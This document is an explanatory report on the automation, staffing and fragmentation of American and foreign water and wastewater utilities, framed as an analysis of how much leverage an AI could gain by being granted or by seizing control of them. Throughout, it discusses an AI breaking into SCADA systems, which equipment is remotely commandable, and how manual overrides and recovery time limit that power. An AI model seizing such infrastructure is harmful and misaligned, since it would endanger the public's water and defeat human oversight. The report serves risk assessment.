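# Automation and fragmentation of water and wastewater utilities, and what they mean for AI control

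## How water and wastewater utilities work and how they are controlled

Water and wastewater utilities supply drinking water to homes and businesses and carry their sewage away for treatment. Software already turns much of their equipment on and off, and some utilities have begun to let machine-learning models choose chemical doses and pump schedules. Would an AI that controlled water utilities have much power over the people they serve, or does the structure of the sector prevent it? A utility could give an AI control of its plant, or an AI could take control by breaking into the computers that run the plant.

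The sector is far more fragmented than most essential services. The United States has over 148,000 public water systems, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Information about Public Water Systems*. These include campgrounds and petrol stations with their own supply, as well as community water systems, which serve the same population all year round. The systems vary in equipment as well as size. Kubel, in *Process Instrumentation and Controls*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes fully automated plants that have staff only during the day shift, and others that use little technology and rely on manual operation.

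### From source to tap

A utility draws water from a river, lake or reservoir, or pumps it from underground. It must first decide how much to take. The raw-water pumps determine the flow through the rest of the treatment plant, and operators commonly set that flow themselves by choosing how many pumps to run. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Guidelines for the Design, Construction and Operation of Water and Sewerage Systems* advise changing the rate gradually and only when necessary, because a steady flow gives more consistent treatment.

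The plant then cleans the water, usually in the five steps described in *How Water Treatment Works*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In coagulation, staff add a chemical, often an aluminium or iron compound, that binds dirt and other small particles together. They must choose the dose, and the right dose depends on the cloudiness, acidity and temperature of the incoming water. One traditional way to find it is the jar test, in which staff stir samples of raw water with different doses and see which clears best. *A Study on the Introduction of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Jeong, 2020) describes staff at K-water, South Korea's state water company, setting doses with jar tests and a lookup table. According to Jeong, this method cannot keep up with sudden changes in the river.

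Gentle stirring, or flocculation, gathers the particles into heavier clumps called flocs, and operators choose the mixing speed. The flocs sink in a settling basin, and operators decide when to draw off the sludge. The clearer water on top passes through filters of sand, gravel or charcoal. These gradually clog, so operators decide when to stop a filter and wash it by running water backwards through it. In the last step, disinfection, chlorine or a related chemical kills the remaining germs. Operators choose a dose that leaves a little disinfectant in the water to protect it on its way through the pipes. Ultraviolet light and ozone disinfect well inside the plant but don't protect the water after it leaves.

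Groundwater carries less sediment and fewer germs than river or lake water and typically needs less treatment. A small town with a good well may have little to control besides a pump and a chlorine feeder.

Treated water goes into storage tanks and out through the pipes, and operators decide how full to keep the tanks and which pumps to run. Washington State Department of Health's *Pump Controls* gives the minimum pressure in the pipes as 30 pounds per square inch, or 20 while firefighters are drawing water. Operators make choices like these throughout the day. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023) gives as examples which pumps to run, how much alum (an aluminium coagulant) to dose and how high to fill a tank.

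### From drain to river

Sewage runs downhill through the sewers wherever the ground allows. Elsewhere, it collects in a pit called a lift station, and pumps raise it to the next stretch of pipe. The control decision is how high the sewage can rise in the pit before the pumps start. If they start too late, or not at all, sewage backs up and spills.

At the treatment plant, screens catch rags and debris, and a first set of tanks lets the heavier solids settle. Operators decide when to clean the screens and when to pump out the sludge. Bacteria do most of the remaining treatment. In the common activated sludge process, they consume dissolved waste in an aerated tank and then settle out in a second tank. Pumps return most of the settled bacteria to the aerated tank and remove the surplus. Running this process means deciding how much air to blow in, how much sludge to return and how much to remove.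 Some plants also add chemicals to remove phosphorus, and many disinfect the water with chlorine or ultraviolet light before releasing it to a river. The measurements in the Government of Ontario's *Instrumentation and Control* correspond to these decisions: sewage flow, sludge pumping and return rates, and the doses of chlorine and phosphorus-removing chemicals.

Olsson (2020), in *Urban water supply automation*, writes that automation and control have been far more extensive in sewers and wastewater plants than in water supply. A wastewater failure also harms people differently from a water supply failure, because taps keep running while sewage pollutes streams and floods basements.

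### A well pump and a water tower

A well pump that fills a water tower shows how the control equipment works together. Suppose the tank is 10 metres deep, and the utility wants the pump to start when the level falls to 6 metres and stop when it reaches 9. These two target values are called setpoints.

A sensor near the bottom of the tank measures pressure. Each metre of water adds about 9.8 kilopascals, so a reading of 59 kilopascals means a level of 6 metres. The sensor converts the reading into an electric current, conventionally 4 milliamps for an empty tank and 20 for a full one, so a level of 6 metres produces 13.6 milliamps. A cable or radio link carries the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and chemical feeders. The PLC repeatedly compares the level with the setpoints. It starts the pump when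 the town's water use lowers the level to 6 metres and stops it when the level reaches 9 metres. The three-metre gap keeps the pump from switching on and off every few minutes, which would wear out its motor.

This is closed-loop control, in which the equipment's settings change in response to measurements without a person approving each change. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes it from open-loop control, in which equipment follows established settings, as a pump on a timer does, and from manual mode, in which people do everything.

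Chemical dosing often works a little differently. A meter measures the flow of water, and the feeder adds chemical in proportion. At a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour needs 2 kilograms of chemical an hour, and twice the flow needs 4. Engineers call this feedforward, because the correction comes before the result is known, and many would reserve "closed loop" for systems that also measure the result. Olsson recommends using both, feedforward for an early correction and feedback for precision. When the feeder responds only to flow, it calculates how much chemical to add, but a person still sets the dose per litre.

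Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is the software and communications that let operators monitor and control equipment remotely. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls the field equipment at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send it new setpoints. An operator expecting a hot day might raise the tower's start level from 6 metres to 7, but the PLC at the well would still do the switching. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador asks designers to put the control logic in the PLC, not in the computer that runs the operator's screen.

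Under that arrangement, anyone who can write setpoints from the control centre can command the pump, but only within the range that the PLC's program accepts. Anyone who can rewrite the program can remove that limit. Neither can use software to override a switch wired directly to the motor starter, such as the low-level switches that the same guidelines call for to shut down the pumps.

Rapp and colleagues, citing a 2020 source, report that 93% of North American water utilities have SCADA. But a utility might count as having it even if its system displays tank levels and controls very little.

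### Six levels of automation

How automated a process is depends mostly on who or what chooses its settings. Automation can be divided into six levels, and the tower's pump could run at any of them.

| Step | Level of automation | How the tower's pump would run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand operation | An operator reads a gauge and works the pump at a switch. |
| 2 | Local automatic control | A float, pressure switch or PLC starts and stops the pump at fixed levels. Nobody elsewhere can see or change them. |
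| 3 | Remote supervision | Local control continues, and operators watch the level and change the setpoints through SCADA. |
| 4 | Advisory mode | A model recommends setpoints, and an operator decides whether to apply them. |
| 5 | Setpoints chosen by a model under an operator's watch | The model applies its own setpoints, and an operator on duty can override them. |
| 6 | Unattended operation | The model chooses and applies setpoints with nobody on duty. People come for maintenance or after an alarm. |

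A plant that runs unattended is on step 6 only if its settings are also chosen with nobody there. According to the Washington State Department of Health, many small water systems have a single well whose pump starts when a pressure switch senses falling pressure in the supply line. Such a pump can run all night with no computer and nobody nearby. But a person chose the switch's pressure setting, which doesn't change on its own, so the well is on step 2.

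Industry has produced several similar ladders. The *Wastewater SCADA maturity curve*, from the engineering consultancy AECOM, also has six rungs, from manual pumps and paper records to autonomous decisions across a whole sewage plant. Its middle rungs mark increasingly sophisticated feedback and prediction, but none is specifically for a model that only advises. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, describes levels from 0 to 5 for chemical and other process plants. At level 3, selected units run semi-autonomously and people step in when conditions leave a defined range.

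To judge how much power AI has, we need to separate systems that advise operators from systems that act. In August 2024, the South Korean company SK Ecoplant announced that its AI, which had until then only suggested settings to operators, would now choose and apply them without an operator's intervention, according to the Asia Business Daily article *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. K-water's Hwaseong plant looks like a case of step 5. A conference summary from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes AI calculating the chemical doses there with minimal human involvement, yet the plant has 25 employees and runs two shifts with teams of four.

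In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, including agencies from six other countries, advise operators to limit active AI control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also call for a failsafe that returns any process under AI control to ordinary automation or manual operation. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

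A single plant can operate at several levels of automation at once. When Jeong rated K-water's waterworks process by process in 2020, water intake was manual, while chemical injection, mixing, filtration, chlorine and ozone were all semi-automatic, though people worked out the chemical dose. Those ratings are too old to describe K-water now, but such unevenness is normal. The ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm, expects different parts of one plant to be at different levels of maturity. A report that a utility "uses AI" therefore means little unless we know which process uses it and at what level of automation.

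The upper steps describe authority that people have granted. For an AI that seized control, the important change is between steps 2 and 3, where remote supervision begins. The well on its pressure switch has no system to log into, but an intruder who gets into a utility's SCADA system can give many of the commands an operator can, even if the utility has never bought a machine-learning model.

### What leverage means

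Leverage here means the power to change or withhold water service for many people, for long enough to matter, against the wishes of those responsible for it. A model that runs a plant has a good deal of authority over its equipment, but it has very little leverage if a manager can switch the model off at any moment.

An AI's leverage depends on how many people a loss of service would affect, what share of the equipment the AI can command, what its commands do, and how long people take to restore service. These factors roughly multiply, so leverage is small if any one of them is very small. Command over every pump in a large city gives an AI little leverage if crews can restore water in twenty minutes. A month without water would be bad for a hamlet, but it would give an AI leverage over very few people.

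If a water tower serves only 500 people, there is a limit to how much anyone can gain by controlling its pump, whatever the software can do. An AI could gain more only by controlling many utilities at once, or one very large one.

The share of equipment the AI controls matters because utilities have a lot of equipment that no network reaches, such as valves that turn only by hand. Which equipment it controls also matters. An AI that controlled the chlorine feeder but not the pumps could spoil the water but not shut it off.

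A command's effect depends partly on physics. If the well pump stops when the water level in the tower is 9 metres, nobody notices until the town has used up the tank. A chemical feeder can deliver no more than its motor and supply tank allow. Many commands, such as raising the level at which the pump starts from 6 metres to 7, hardly affect anyone.

Recovery time depends on people. An operator can end an AI's command over a pump by driving to the well and switching the pump to hand control, and the Newfoundland and Labrador guidelines require even automatic plants to keep manual operation for all equipment. But operators have to know how to run the equipment by hand. Olsson, citing the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a paradox of automation in which operators' contribution becomes more crucial as the automatic system becomes more efficient, although they are less involved from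 day to day. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. More automation could therefore increase an AI's leverage in two ways, by putting more equipment within its reach and by lengthening the time people need to take back control.

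## How many utilities there are and how many people each serves

About 50,000 community water systems supply American homes, but the largest 400 to 600 of them supply half the people who rely on such systems. An AI would need to control a great many utilities to reach everyone, but far fewer to reach a large part of the population.

### The American counts

In 2021 the US had 146,585 public water systems, of which 49,738 (34%) were community systems, according to EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024). EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* estimates that community systems serve about 90% of the population. Most other Americans have private wells.

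The total number of public water systems depends on how one queries the federal database. EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America* counts 154,106 systems active during 2022, and warns that its figures may differ from those in other reports that use the same data. *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*, by the research group Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), counts 142,489 in data from July 2025. The number of community systems is steadier; EDGI found 49,138, about 1% fewer than in 2021.

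Sewage treatment is less fragmented than drinking water supply. EPA (2024) counted 17,544 publicly owned treatment works in January 2022, serving 270.4 million people, or 82% of the population. Each serves about 15,400 people on average, compared with 6,300 for each community water system. EPA still gave the same wastewater figures in November 2026. Many of the remaining households have septic tanks, which are not connected to any network.

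EPA sorts water systems into five size bands by the number of people they serve. *Small Water Systems* (Humphreys, 2022), a report for the US Congress, counts the community systems in each band using EPA data for mid-2022, but it combines the top two bands, which divide at 100,000 people. It gives the population served for only two groups: small systems, which serve 10,000 people or fewer, and all larger systems.

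| People served by each system | Community systems | Share of systems | People served in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | 26,682 | 54% | Included in the subtotal |
| 501 to 3,300 | 13,308 | 27% | Included in the subtotal |
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 4,992 | 10% | Included in the subtotal |
| **All small systems** | **44,982** | **91%** | **About 54 million (17%)** |
| Over 10,000 | 4,461 | 9% | About 264 million (83%) |
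| **Total** | **49,443** | **100%** | **About 318 million** |

More than half of the country's community systems are in the first row of the table, and together they supply at most about 4% of the people. Even if each of them served the full 500 people, their combined total would be 13.3 million.

In its report to Congress, EPA gives the share of people served by systems with more than 10,000 customers as 79%, compared with 83% in Humphreys. EPA describes its figure as a share of the US population, which includes people with private wells, while Humphreys counts only people on community systems. That would explain most of the gap, since the 264 million people served by these larger systems are about 80% of everyone in the country.

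### How many systems supply half the people

EPA put the number of people on community systems at 315.6 million in 2021, so half is 157.8 million. The water policy scholar Teodoro (2020) wrote that the largest 434 systems serve nearly half of the US population, which is the best available starting point for counting the systems that supply those 157.8 million people.

The US population was about 331 million in 2020. If "nearly half" means between 45% and 49%, those 434 systems served between 149 and 162 million people. That range includes the target of 157.8 million, so the number of systems needed to reach the target must be fairly close to 434.

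The campaign group Food & Water Watch (2025) counted 448 systems that each serve over 100,000 people, so the 434th largest probably serves slightly more than that. At the low end of the range, the 434 systems serve about 9 million fewer people than the target. Reaching it would take another 90 to 100 systems, for a total of about 530. At the high end, they serve about 4 million more than the target, and around 390 systems would be enough.

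Teodoro may instead have meant nearly half of the people on community systems, a slightly smaller group. In that case, the shortfall could be as large as 16 million people and the total about 600 systems. Across both readings, between 400 and 600 systems, or about 1% of all community systems, supply half the people. The sources date from different years, but city water systems change size slowly, so this shouldn't change the estimate much.

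If there are 500 systems in the top group, they serve about 316,000 people each on average. The average small system serves about 1,200. To interrupt water for a million people, someone would therefore need to control three or four average systems from the top group, more than 800 average small ones, or the system of one very large city.

Fragmentation therefore protects people unevenly. An attacker gains little by targeting a small town, but the existence of 49,000 other systems gives residents of a large city much less protection.

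The number of systems also doesn't measure exactly how many things an AI would have to control. A large city may have several treatment plants and dozens of pumping stations, so getting into one part of its network might not be enough. On the other hand, the count can overstate how dispersed the water supply is, because some systems treat little or no water themselves. EPA calls a system "consecutive" if it receives at least some of its treated water from another system, known as a wholesaler. Ten suburbs that buy all their water from one city count as ten systems, but a failure at the city's treatment plant could affect all ten.

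### Why there are so many

Water supply began as a local service in most places and remains one. Teodoro estimates that 84% of Americans get their drinking water from local government utilities, whereas investor-owned companies dominate the energy sector. In Humphreys's data, local governments own 24,163 community systems, including 85% of all those that serve more than 10,000 people.

Private owners have nearly as many systems, 22,577, but 83% of these serve 500 people or fewer. They typically run the water system as a sideline to another business, such as a mobile home park, or as part of a homeowners' association.

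Small systems also form at the edges of cities, near larger utilities. National Academies' *Safe Water From Every Tap* (1997) explains that developers of new housing may avoid taking water from the central city to save on development costs. The developer runs the system at first, then hands it to a homeowners' association that may be poorly equipped to run it. The town of Aroma Park, Illinois, had its own system although a major utility was only two miles away. This pattern has left some metropolitan areas with a patchwork of suppliers. EPA cites the Twin Cities region of Minnesota as an example of municipal systems mixed in with those of homeowners' associations and mobile home parks.

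Groundwater makes fragmentation easier, because a settlement above a good aquifer can drill its own well instead of sharing a river intake and treatment plant with its neighbours. About 76% of community systems rely entirely on groundwater.

Water is also heavy and cheap, which makes it a poor thing to transport. A cubic metre weighs a tonne, so a town of 10,000 people using 300 litres each per day needs 3,000 tonnes daily. Lifting that much water 100 metres takes at least 820 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which might cost a little over $100. A town can afford that, so the pipe is usually the bigger obstacle. If a water main costs $500,000 per kilometre and the nearest large utility is 8 kilometres away, the pipe would cost $4 million. That is $1,000 per home for a town with 4,000 homes, but $20,000 per home for a village with 200.

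Electricity is much easier than water to send over long distances, and far fewer utilities supply it. Humphreys notes that 2,938 electric utilities operated in the United States in 2019, about one for every 17 community water systems. Large regional grids connect most of those electric utilities, so a disturbance in one place can spread to others. There is no national water grid, so if the pumps stop in one town, the next town usually isn't affected unless the two share a supply.

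### What a merger joins

Fewer utilities would not necessarily mean more concentrated control, because a merger can combine two systems' ownership, management or pipes, and each of these affects an AI's leverage differently.

Two neighbouring towns might each have a well, a water tower and a PLC that runs the pump. If one company buys both systems, the PLCs may still be unconnected, in which case an intruder in one town's controls can't use them to reach the other's. If the company puts both wells on the same SCADA system, it can run them from one control room and save on staff, but anyone who takes over that control room can command both pumps.

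The towns could also keep separate ownership and hire the same contractor to run their systems. Humphreys describes several kinds of voluntary partnership, including management assistance agreements and looser arrangements such as buying chemicals jointly. Joint purchasing doesn't affect who can operate the equipment. But a contractor who can log in to both towns' equipment controls both systems, even though they are still listed as two independent utilities in official statistics.

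Connecting two towns' water pipes can either reduce or increase an AI's leverage. If both wells stay in service, each town can help the other when its pump fails, and an AI would have to disable both wells to cut off either town. But towns often connect so that one of them can close a failing well or avoid building a treatment plant. Both towns then depend on the remaining source, and control over it affects them both.

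American Water is the largest regulated water company in the United States. In a typical change of ownership, its New Jersey subsidiary completed its purchase of Hopewell Borough's municipal water system on 30 June 2026 for $6.4 million (American Water, 2026). Whether the sale also gave anyone a new way to control Hopewell's pumps depends on how the company connects and runs them.

### Consolidation so far

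The number of community systems has been falling slowly for decades. Humphreys reports about 62,000 in 1980, serving some 200 million people. By 2022 the number of systems had fallen by about 20%, while the number of people served had grown by much more than that. Some systems merged to cope with new drinking water rules, and others lost so many residents that they fell below the legal threshold of 25 people.

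Humphreys cites an estimate by the American Water Works Association, an industry body, that about 350 systems a year stopped operating over two decades. The net decline has recently been smaller. It was about 140 a year between 2017 and 2021, when EPA's figures fell from more than 50,300 systems to about 49,700, and about 100 a year between mid-2022 and July 2025. New systems presumably replaced many of those that closed, although changes in reporting could explain part of the difference. At 100 to 140 a year, halving the number of systems would take roughly two centuries.

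Larger systems have meanwhile become more common. In an EPA survey that Humphreys cites, the number of systems serving 500 people or fewer fell by about 3,300 between 2000 and 2006, while the number serving 10,000 or more grew by 508. Population growth would produce some of that increase even without mergers.

Governments have mostly encouraged consolidation without forcing it. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 lets states require a system that repeatedly breaks health standards to assess whether it should merge or change owners, but it does not let them order the merger. In 2024 the EPA proposed a rule for how these assessments should work. Since 2015, California has been able to order a failing system to join a neighbouring one.

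Mergers are slow partly because the systems that most need to merge are unattractive to other utilities. EPA, as quoted by Humphreys, blames most violations of drinking water law on ageing infrastructure, worker shortages and a shrinking base of paying customers. A healthy utility that absorbs such a system takes on the old pipes, and the utility's existing customers may have to help pay for them. Local officials may also not want to give up control over water rates. Private buyers have met resistance too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why this big water-and-sewer merger doesn’t impress investors, so far* (2026) reports that American Water and Aqua, the water business of Essential Utilities, have both struggled to privatise local systems.

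Those two companies plan to merge, in the sector's largest current consolidation. They announced the deal in October 2025, and their shareholders approved it in February 2026. Morningstar's *WTRG*, an investment analysis, values the combination at $63 billion including debt and describes it as by far the largest investor-owned water utility in the country. Essential Utilities says the combined company would have more than 4.7 million water and wastewater connections, and WHYY's *American Water, Essential Utilities to merge, creating $40B public water utility* says it would serve more than 2,000 communities.

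The deal also shows how many regulators must approve a merger of this kind. By late July 2026, Virginia, Ohio and Kentucky had approved it, and the companies had reached a settlement in principle in Texas (Eichelberger, 2026, *American Water-Essential deal has regulatory hearings in Pa., NJ in August*). Pennsylvania, New Jersey, North Carolina and Illinois were still reviewing it. In September the companies filed a settlement in Pennsylvania that some parties had not joined (secwatch.observer, 2026, *American Water, Essential Utilities file non-unanimous settlement with PaPUC for merger*). The state's utility commission makes the final decision there. On 6 November, American Water (2026) announced that Illinois had approved the deal. The companies also need federal antitrust clearance, according to WaterWorld. In early November, Morningstar expected the deal to close in the first quarter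 of 2027.

Even this merger would leave most of the sector unchanged. American Water serves about 14 million people and Essential about 5.5 million, including its gas customers. Together they serve at most 19.5 million people, or about 6% of the number on community water systems. That is an average of fewer than 10,000 people in each of the 2,000 communities they serve.

The merger would make Essential a subsidiary of American Water. It would not connect water systems in, for example, Ohio and Virginia. The companies could keep separate control systems for years, or they could save money by moving hundreds of plants onto shared software with shared logins. That choice would affect an AI's potential leverage more than the change in ownership.

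### Other countries

Several wealthy countries have far fewer water utilities per person than the United States. The figures below are rounded and are for the early to mid-2020s.

| Country | Drinking water utilities | Average number of people per utility |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 16 main companies | Nearly 4 million |
| Netherlands | 10 | 1.8 million |
| South Korea | About 160 | 320,000 |
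| Japan | About 3,700 | 33,000 |
| France | About 11,000 | 6,000 |
| United States | About 49,700 | 6,300 |

In England and Wales, a 1973 law replaced more than a thousand local bodies with ten regional authorities, which the government privatised in 1989. Of today's 16 main companies, eleven handle both water and sewage and five supply only water. The Netherlands also consolidated under government pressure. It had about 200 water companies in the mid-twentieth century and now has ten, all publicly owned, while 21 separate water boards treat the sewage. These cases suggest that when national governments insist on consolidation, it can go much faster than it has in the United States.

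A regional company is a more valuable target than a typical American utility because its control room may supervise plants that serve millions of people. But the towns it serves may draw on different rivers and wells, and each site's equipment may keep working under local control if the link to the control room fails.

France is almost exactly as fragmented as the United States by this measure, because responsibility for water lies with communes, its smallest units of local government, or groups of them. But many hire one of a few large companies, such as Veolia, Suez or Saur, to run the service, and these companies supply more than half the population. Counting public authorities therefore makes French water management look much more dispersed than it is. Japan's total is also misleading, because only about 1,300 of its utilities are designed to serve more than 5,000 people, and these supply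 nearly everyone. The other 2,400 or so are village systems.

In South Korea, about 160 local governments supply water to customers. Seoul's city utility alone serves more than 9 million people from six treatment plants. K-water, the state company whose Hwaseong plant uses AI to calculate chemical doses, is mainly a wholesaler. It owns dams, long-distance pipelines and treatment plants, sells water to local governments and industry, and runs some local systems under contract. Many Koreans who pay their water bills to a city therefore depend on K-water's plants. Unlike in England, ownership is concentrated mostly upstream of the local utilities, so K-water can introduce the same control software at plants that supply many cities.

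## Staffing, manual operation and basic control equipment in small utilities

Many of America's 45,000 or so small water systems have little more than a well, a tank and a chlorine feeder. Even with such simple equipment, the pump at many small wells starts and stops automatically, and an operator visits for perhaps an hour a day. This automation could give an AI something to command, which equipment run by hand would not.

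### An operator's day

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has one well and one water tower, which is 10 metres deep and holds 300 cubic metres. If each person uses 300 litres a day, the town uses 300 cubic metres a day, and a pump that delivers 36 cubic metres an hour can supply that in a little over eight hours. If the pump is set to start when the water in the tower falls to 6 metres and stop when it reaches 9, it starts about twice a day, and nobody needs to be there to operate it.

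The operator usually comes in the morning, reads the water meter at the well and the hour meter on the pump, and compares both with the day before. If the pump ran longer than usual to deliver the normal 300 cubic metres, it may be wearing out, or the water level in the well may have dropped. If the town used 400 cubic metres on a cool day, a main has probably broken.

The operator then measures the chlorine by filling a glass vial with tap water, adding a powder that turns pink when chlorine is present, and putting the vial in a handheld meter that measures the colour. The operator also checks how much the chemical tank has lost since yesterday. At a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre, 300 cubic metres of water needs 450 grams of chlorine, or 3.6 litres of a bleach solution that contains 125 grams per litre. If the tank has lost much more than that, the feeder is overdosing or leaking. If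 it has lost nothing, the feeder has stopped. The operator tops up the tank, adjusts the feeder if necessary and writes everything in a log, which is the basis for a monthly report to the state.

The operator spends the rest of the day on other work, such as repairing leaks, flushing hydrants and reading customers' meters. Once a month, the operator sends a water sample to a laboratory to be tested for coliform bacteria, a sign of contamination. In many small towns, the same person also looks after the sewage plant or the roads.

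A town of the same size that draws its water from a river needs much more work from its operators, because they must adjust the coagulant dose and wash the filters. Federal rules require larger surface water systems to measure chlorine continuously as the water leaves the plant. Systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer may instead test it by hand one to four times a day, depending on their size.

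### Who runs small systems

National figures on staffing by system size are scarce, so this estimate is rough. The United States has roughly 120,000 water and wastewater treatment operators for about 49,400 community water systems and 17,500 publicly owned sewage treatment works, an average of fewer than two each. Large plants employ many more than that, because keeping two operators on duty at all hours requires about ten on the payroll. Many small systems must therefore manage with one operator, or part of one operator's time.

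An operator who spends a 40-hour week at one plant leaves it unattended for the other 128 hours, about three-quarters of the time. A small system run by hand can supply water around the clock only if its tank, filled during working hours, holds enough to last until the operator returns. Otherwise, the pump has to switch on and off automatically.

Part-time and contract operators allow the available labour to cover more systems. The owner of a mobile home park may hire a contractor who looks after several similar systems. If each visit takes 45 minutes and the drive to the next system takes 15, one person can visit seven or eight in a day. Each system formally has a qualified operator, but that operator is on site for only about 3% of the day.

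Some of the best evidence on operator shortages comes from Kentucky. *Kentucky Water Workforce Survey 2022* (Koyagi, Ormsbee and colleagues, 2022) received 415 responses from operators and 220 from managers at the state's drinking water and wastewater utilities. Slightly more than half of each group said their utility did not have enough operators, and 55% of managers said vacancies had increased over the previous two years. About 28% of operators and 40% of managers planned to retire within six years.

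Pay was one reason for the shortage. The operators' median wage was $25 an hour, $6 less than the median wage they expected. Median pay ranged from $15 an hour in one rural Appalachian district to $35 in the highest-paying district. A small rural utility may therefore train an operator and then lose them to a larger utility. Still, 65% of operators said they were happy in their jobs.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not of utilities. The survey was anonymous, so ten operators from one understaffed city plant would count ten times as much as a village's only operator. The researchers emailed about 4,200 people and also advertised through trade associations, so the response rate was probably no higher than 15%. People worried about staffing may have been more likely to reply. The findings are good evidence that shortages were widespread in Kentucky in 2022, but they don't show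 how many of the state's small systems lacked an operator.

Koyagi and colleagues also cite national figures from earlier studies. The median age of water and wastewater operators was 46.5, compared with 42.2 for all occupations. According to a 2021 estimate, nearly a third of water workers would retire within a decade.

Small utilities often lack money and management as well as staff. Commonwealth of Kentucky (2023) reported that only about 20.5% of the state's community systems had shown enough technical, managerial and financial capacity to meet the aims of federal drinking water law. This figure overstates the problem, because a system falls short if it fails any one of the state's criteria. The most common failing, found in about 71% of systems, was the lack of an asset management programme, which is a plan for tracking and replacing equipment. A utility without one can deliver safe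 water for years, but it may not know which of its pumps is about to fail or what is connected to its controls.

Federal help is small when divided among so many systems. In July 2026, EPA (2026) announced $30 million for training and technical assistance to small water and wastewater systems and private well owners. If all of it went to small community water systems, each would receive less than $700.

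### Certification

States license operators by examination, and every community water system must have a certified operator in charge. Most states have several grades of certificate, and a complex river-water plant needs a higher-grade operator than a simple well does. In a draft policy, the American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2025) supported compulsory certification for everyone in responsible charge of a treatment plant, a pipe network or a sewer system.

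A utility's certified operator can work off site. Federal guidelines from 1999 require a certified operator to be available, and they accept someone whom the utility can contact in time to act. This allows part-time, contract and remote operation. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Counting Experience for Remote Operation* (2021) describes remote operation as increasingly common, thanks to better instruments and more reliable internet access. The department wrote the policy because some operators, who already controlled much of their treatment process remotely, had asked whether those hours counted towards the experience they needed for certification.

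### Rules on leaving a plant unattended

States differ widely on whether a treatment plant may run unattended. Many draw on the Ten States Standards, published by a board of officials from ten US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The current edition dates from 2022. The board addresses automated and unattended surface water plants in a policy statement, which carries less weight than a standard. According to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*, the standards cover proven technology, while some policy statements recommend how to investigate newer methods that lack enough confirmation for firm limits. Neither the standards nor the policy statements are law by themselves, and each state decides what to enforce.

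Wisconsin, a member of the board, allows unattended operation under conditions that the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Unattended water treatment plant operation* sets out. Any plant that runs remotely or under SCADA must have enough water in storage to give people time to respond to a problem. If the plant treats for acute contaminants, which can make people ill after a short exposure, the utility must also provide:

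- alarms for pump failure, power failure, flooding, intrusion, high or low tank levels, failure of critical equipment, and chemical feeders that stop or leave their intended range
- a manual override for every treatment operation
- a visit by an operator every day, and a named standby operator whenever nobody is on site
- battery backup for the controls
- continuous monitoring of disinfectant and cloudiness where appropriate
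- a manual that explains how to respond to each alarm and how to test the control and communication systems, and a diagram of the plant's critical features, alarms and automatic controls.

If a plant uses surface water, or groundwater that surface water can easily contaminate, the utility must also demonstrate for six months that SCADA can operate the plant before applying to the state to leave it unattended. The application must include a list of every alarm during those six months.

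If the alarms also fail, the daily visit limits the time a fault can go unseen to about a day. The manual override matters more for AI control because it lets the visiting operator run the plant even if the automatic controls are faulty or under someone else's command.

South Carolina's Department of Environmental Services is stricter about surface water, requiring an operator of the appropriate grade to be present whenever a surface water plant is producing drinking water. A small town that uses river water must either pay for someone to stay at the plant or run it only during staffed hours and store enough water for the night. But permits for some simple wastewater plants may allow inspections as rarely as once a week if the plant transmits complete operating data and either poses little risk of toxic pollution or can stop its discharge when necessary.

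Because of these rules, the sites most likely to be staffed are often the most sophisticated ones. A filter plant on a river may have hundreds of sensors and an operator watching them all night, while a village well has a pressure switch and no operator nearby.

### What the control equipment can do

Small systems use fairly few types of control devices. The table places each type on the six-step scale, in which step 2 is local automatic control and step 3 is remote supervision.

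| Equipment | What it does | Step | Can someone elsewhere command it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float or pressure switch | Starts and stops a pump at a fixed level or pressure | 2 | No |
| Timer | Runs a pump at set hours | 2 | No |
| Flow-paced feeder | Adds chemical in proportion to the flow of water | 2 | Only if it has a remote connection |
| Alarm dialler | Phones the operator when something goes wrong | 2 | Usually not |
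| Cellular telemetry for monitoring | Sends readings to a phone or website | Between 2 and 3 | No |
| Cellular telemetry with control | Sends readings and accepts commands | 3 | Yes |
| Full SCADA | Shows the whole system and accepts commands for much of it | 3 | Yes |

A float switch is one of the simplest automatic controls. A float rises and falls with the water in a tank or sewage pit, and at a certain height it tips a switch that starts or stops the pump. A timer is cruder because it runs the pump on a schedule regardless of the water level. If the pump runs for eight hours on a day when the town uses twelve hours' worth of pumped water, the tank level drops, and an operator has to notice and change the schedule.

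Flow-paced feeders need only a little more equipment. A water meter might send an electrical pulse for every 100 litres that passes, and the feeder would inject a fixed amount of bleach at each pulse. To provide 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre with the bleach described above, each injection would be 1.2 millilitres. Many wells don't need the meter because the well pump always delivers about the same flow, so an electrician can wire the feeder to run whenever the pump does.

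An alarm dialler calls the phone numbers on a list one by one until somebody acknowledges the alarm, so a utility can leave its equipment unattended at night. Some models also let a caller switch equipment on or off, but the others don't give anyone a new way to operate it.

Cellular telemetry sends readings over the mobile phone network, which is often cheaper than a radio system or a dedicated line. Some systems also carry commands, an important difference between setups that can look nearly identical. With a read-only connection, an operator can see on a phone that the tank is low but must drive to the pump house to start the pump. If the connection also carries commands, the operator can start the pump remotely, and so can anyone who obtains the operator's login. Cellular modems can also have their own security weaknesses.

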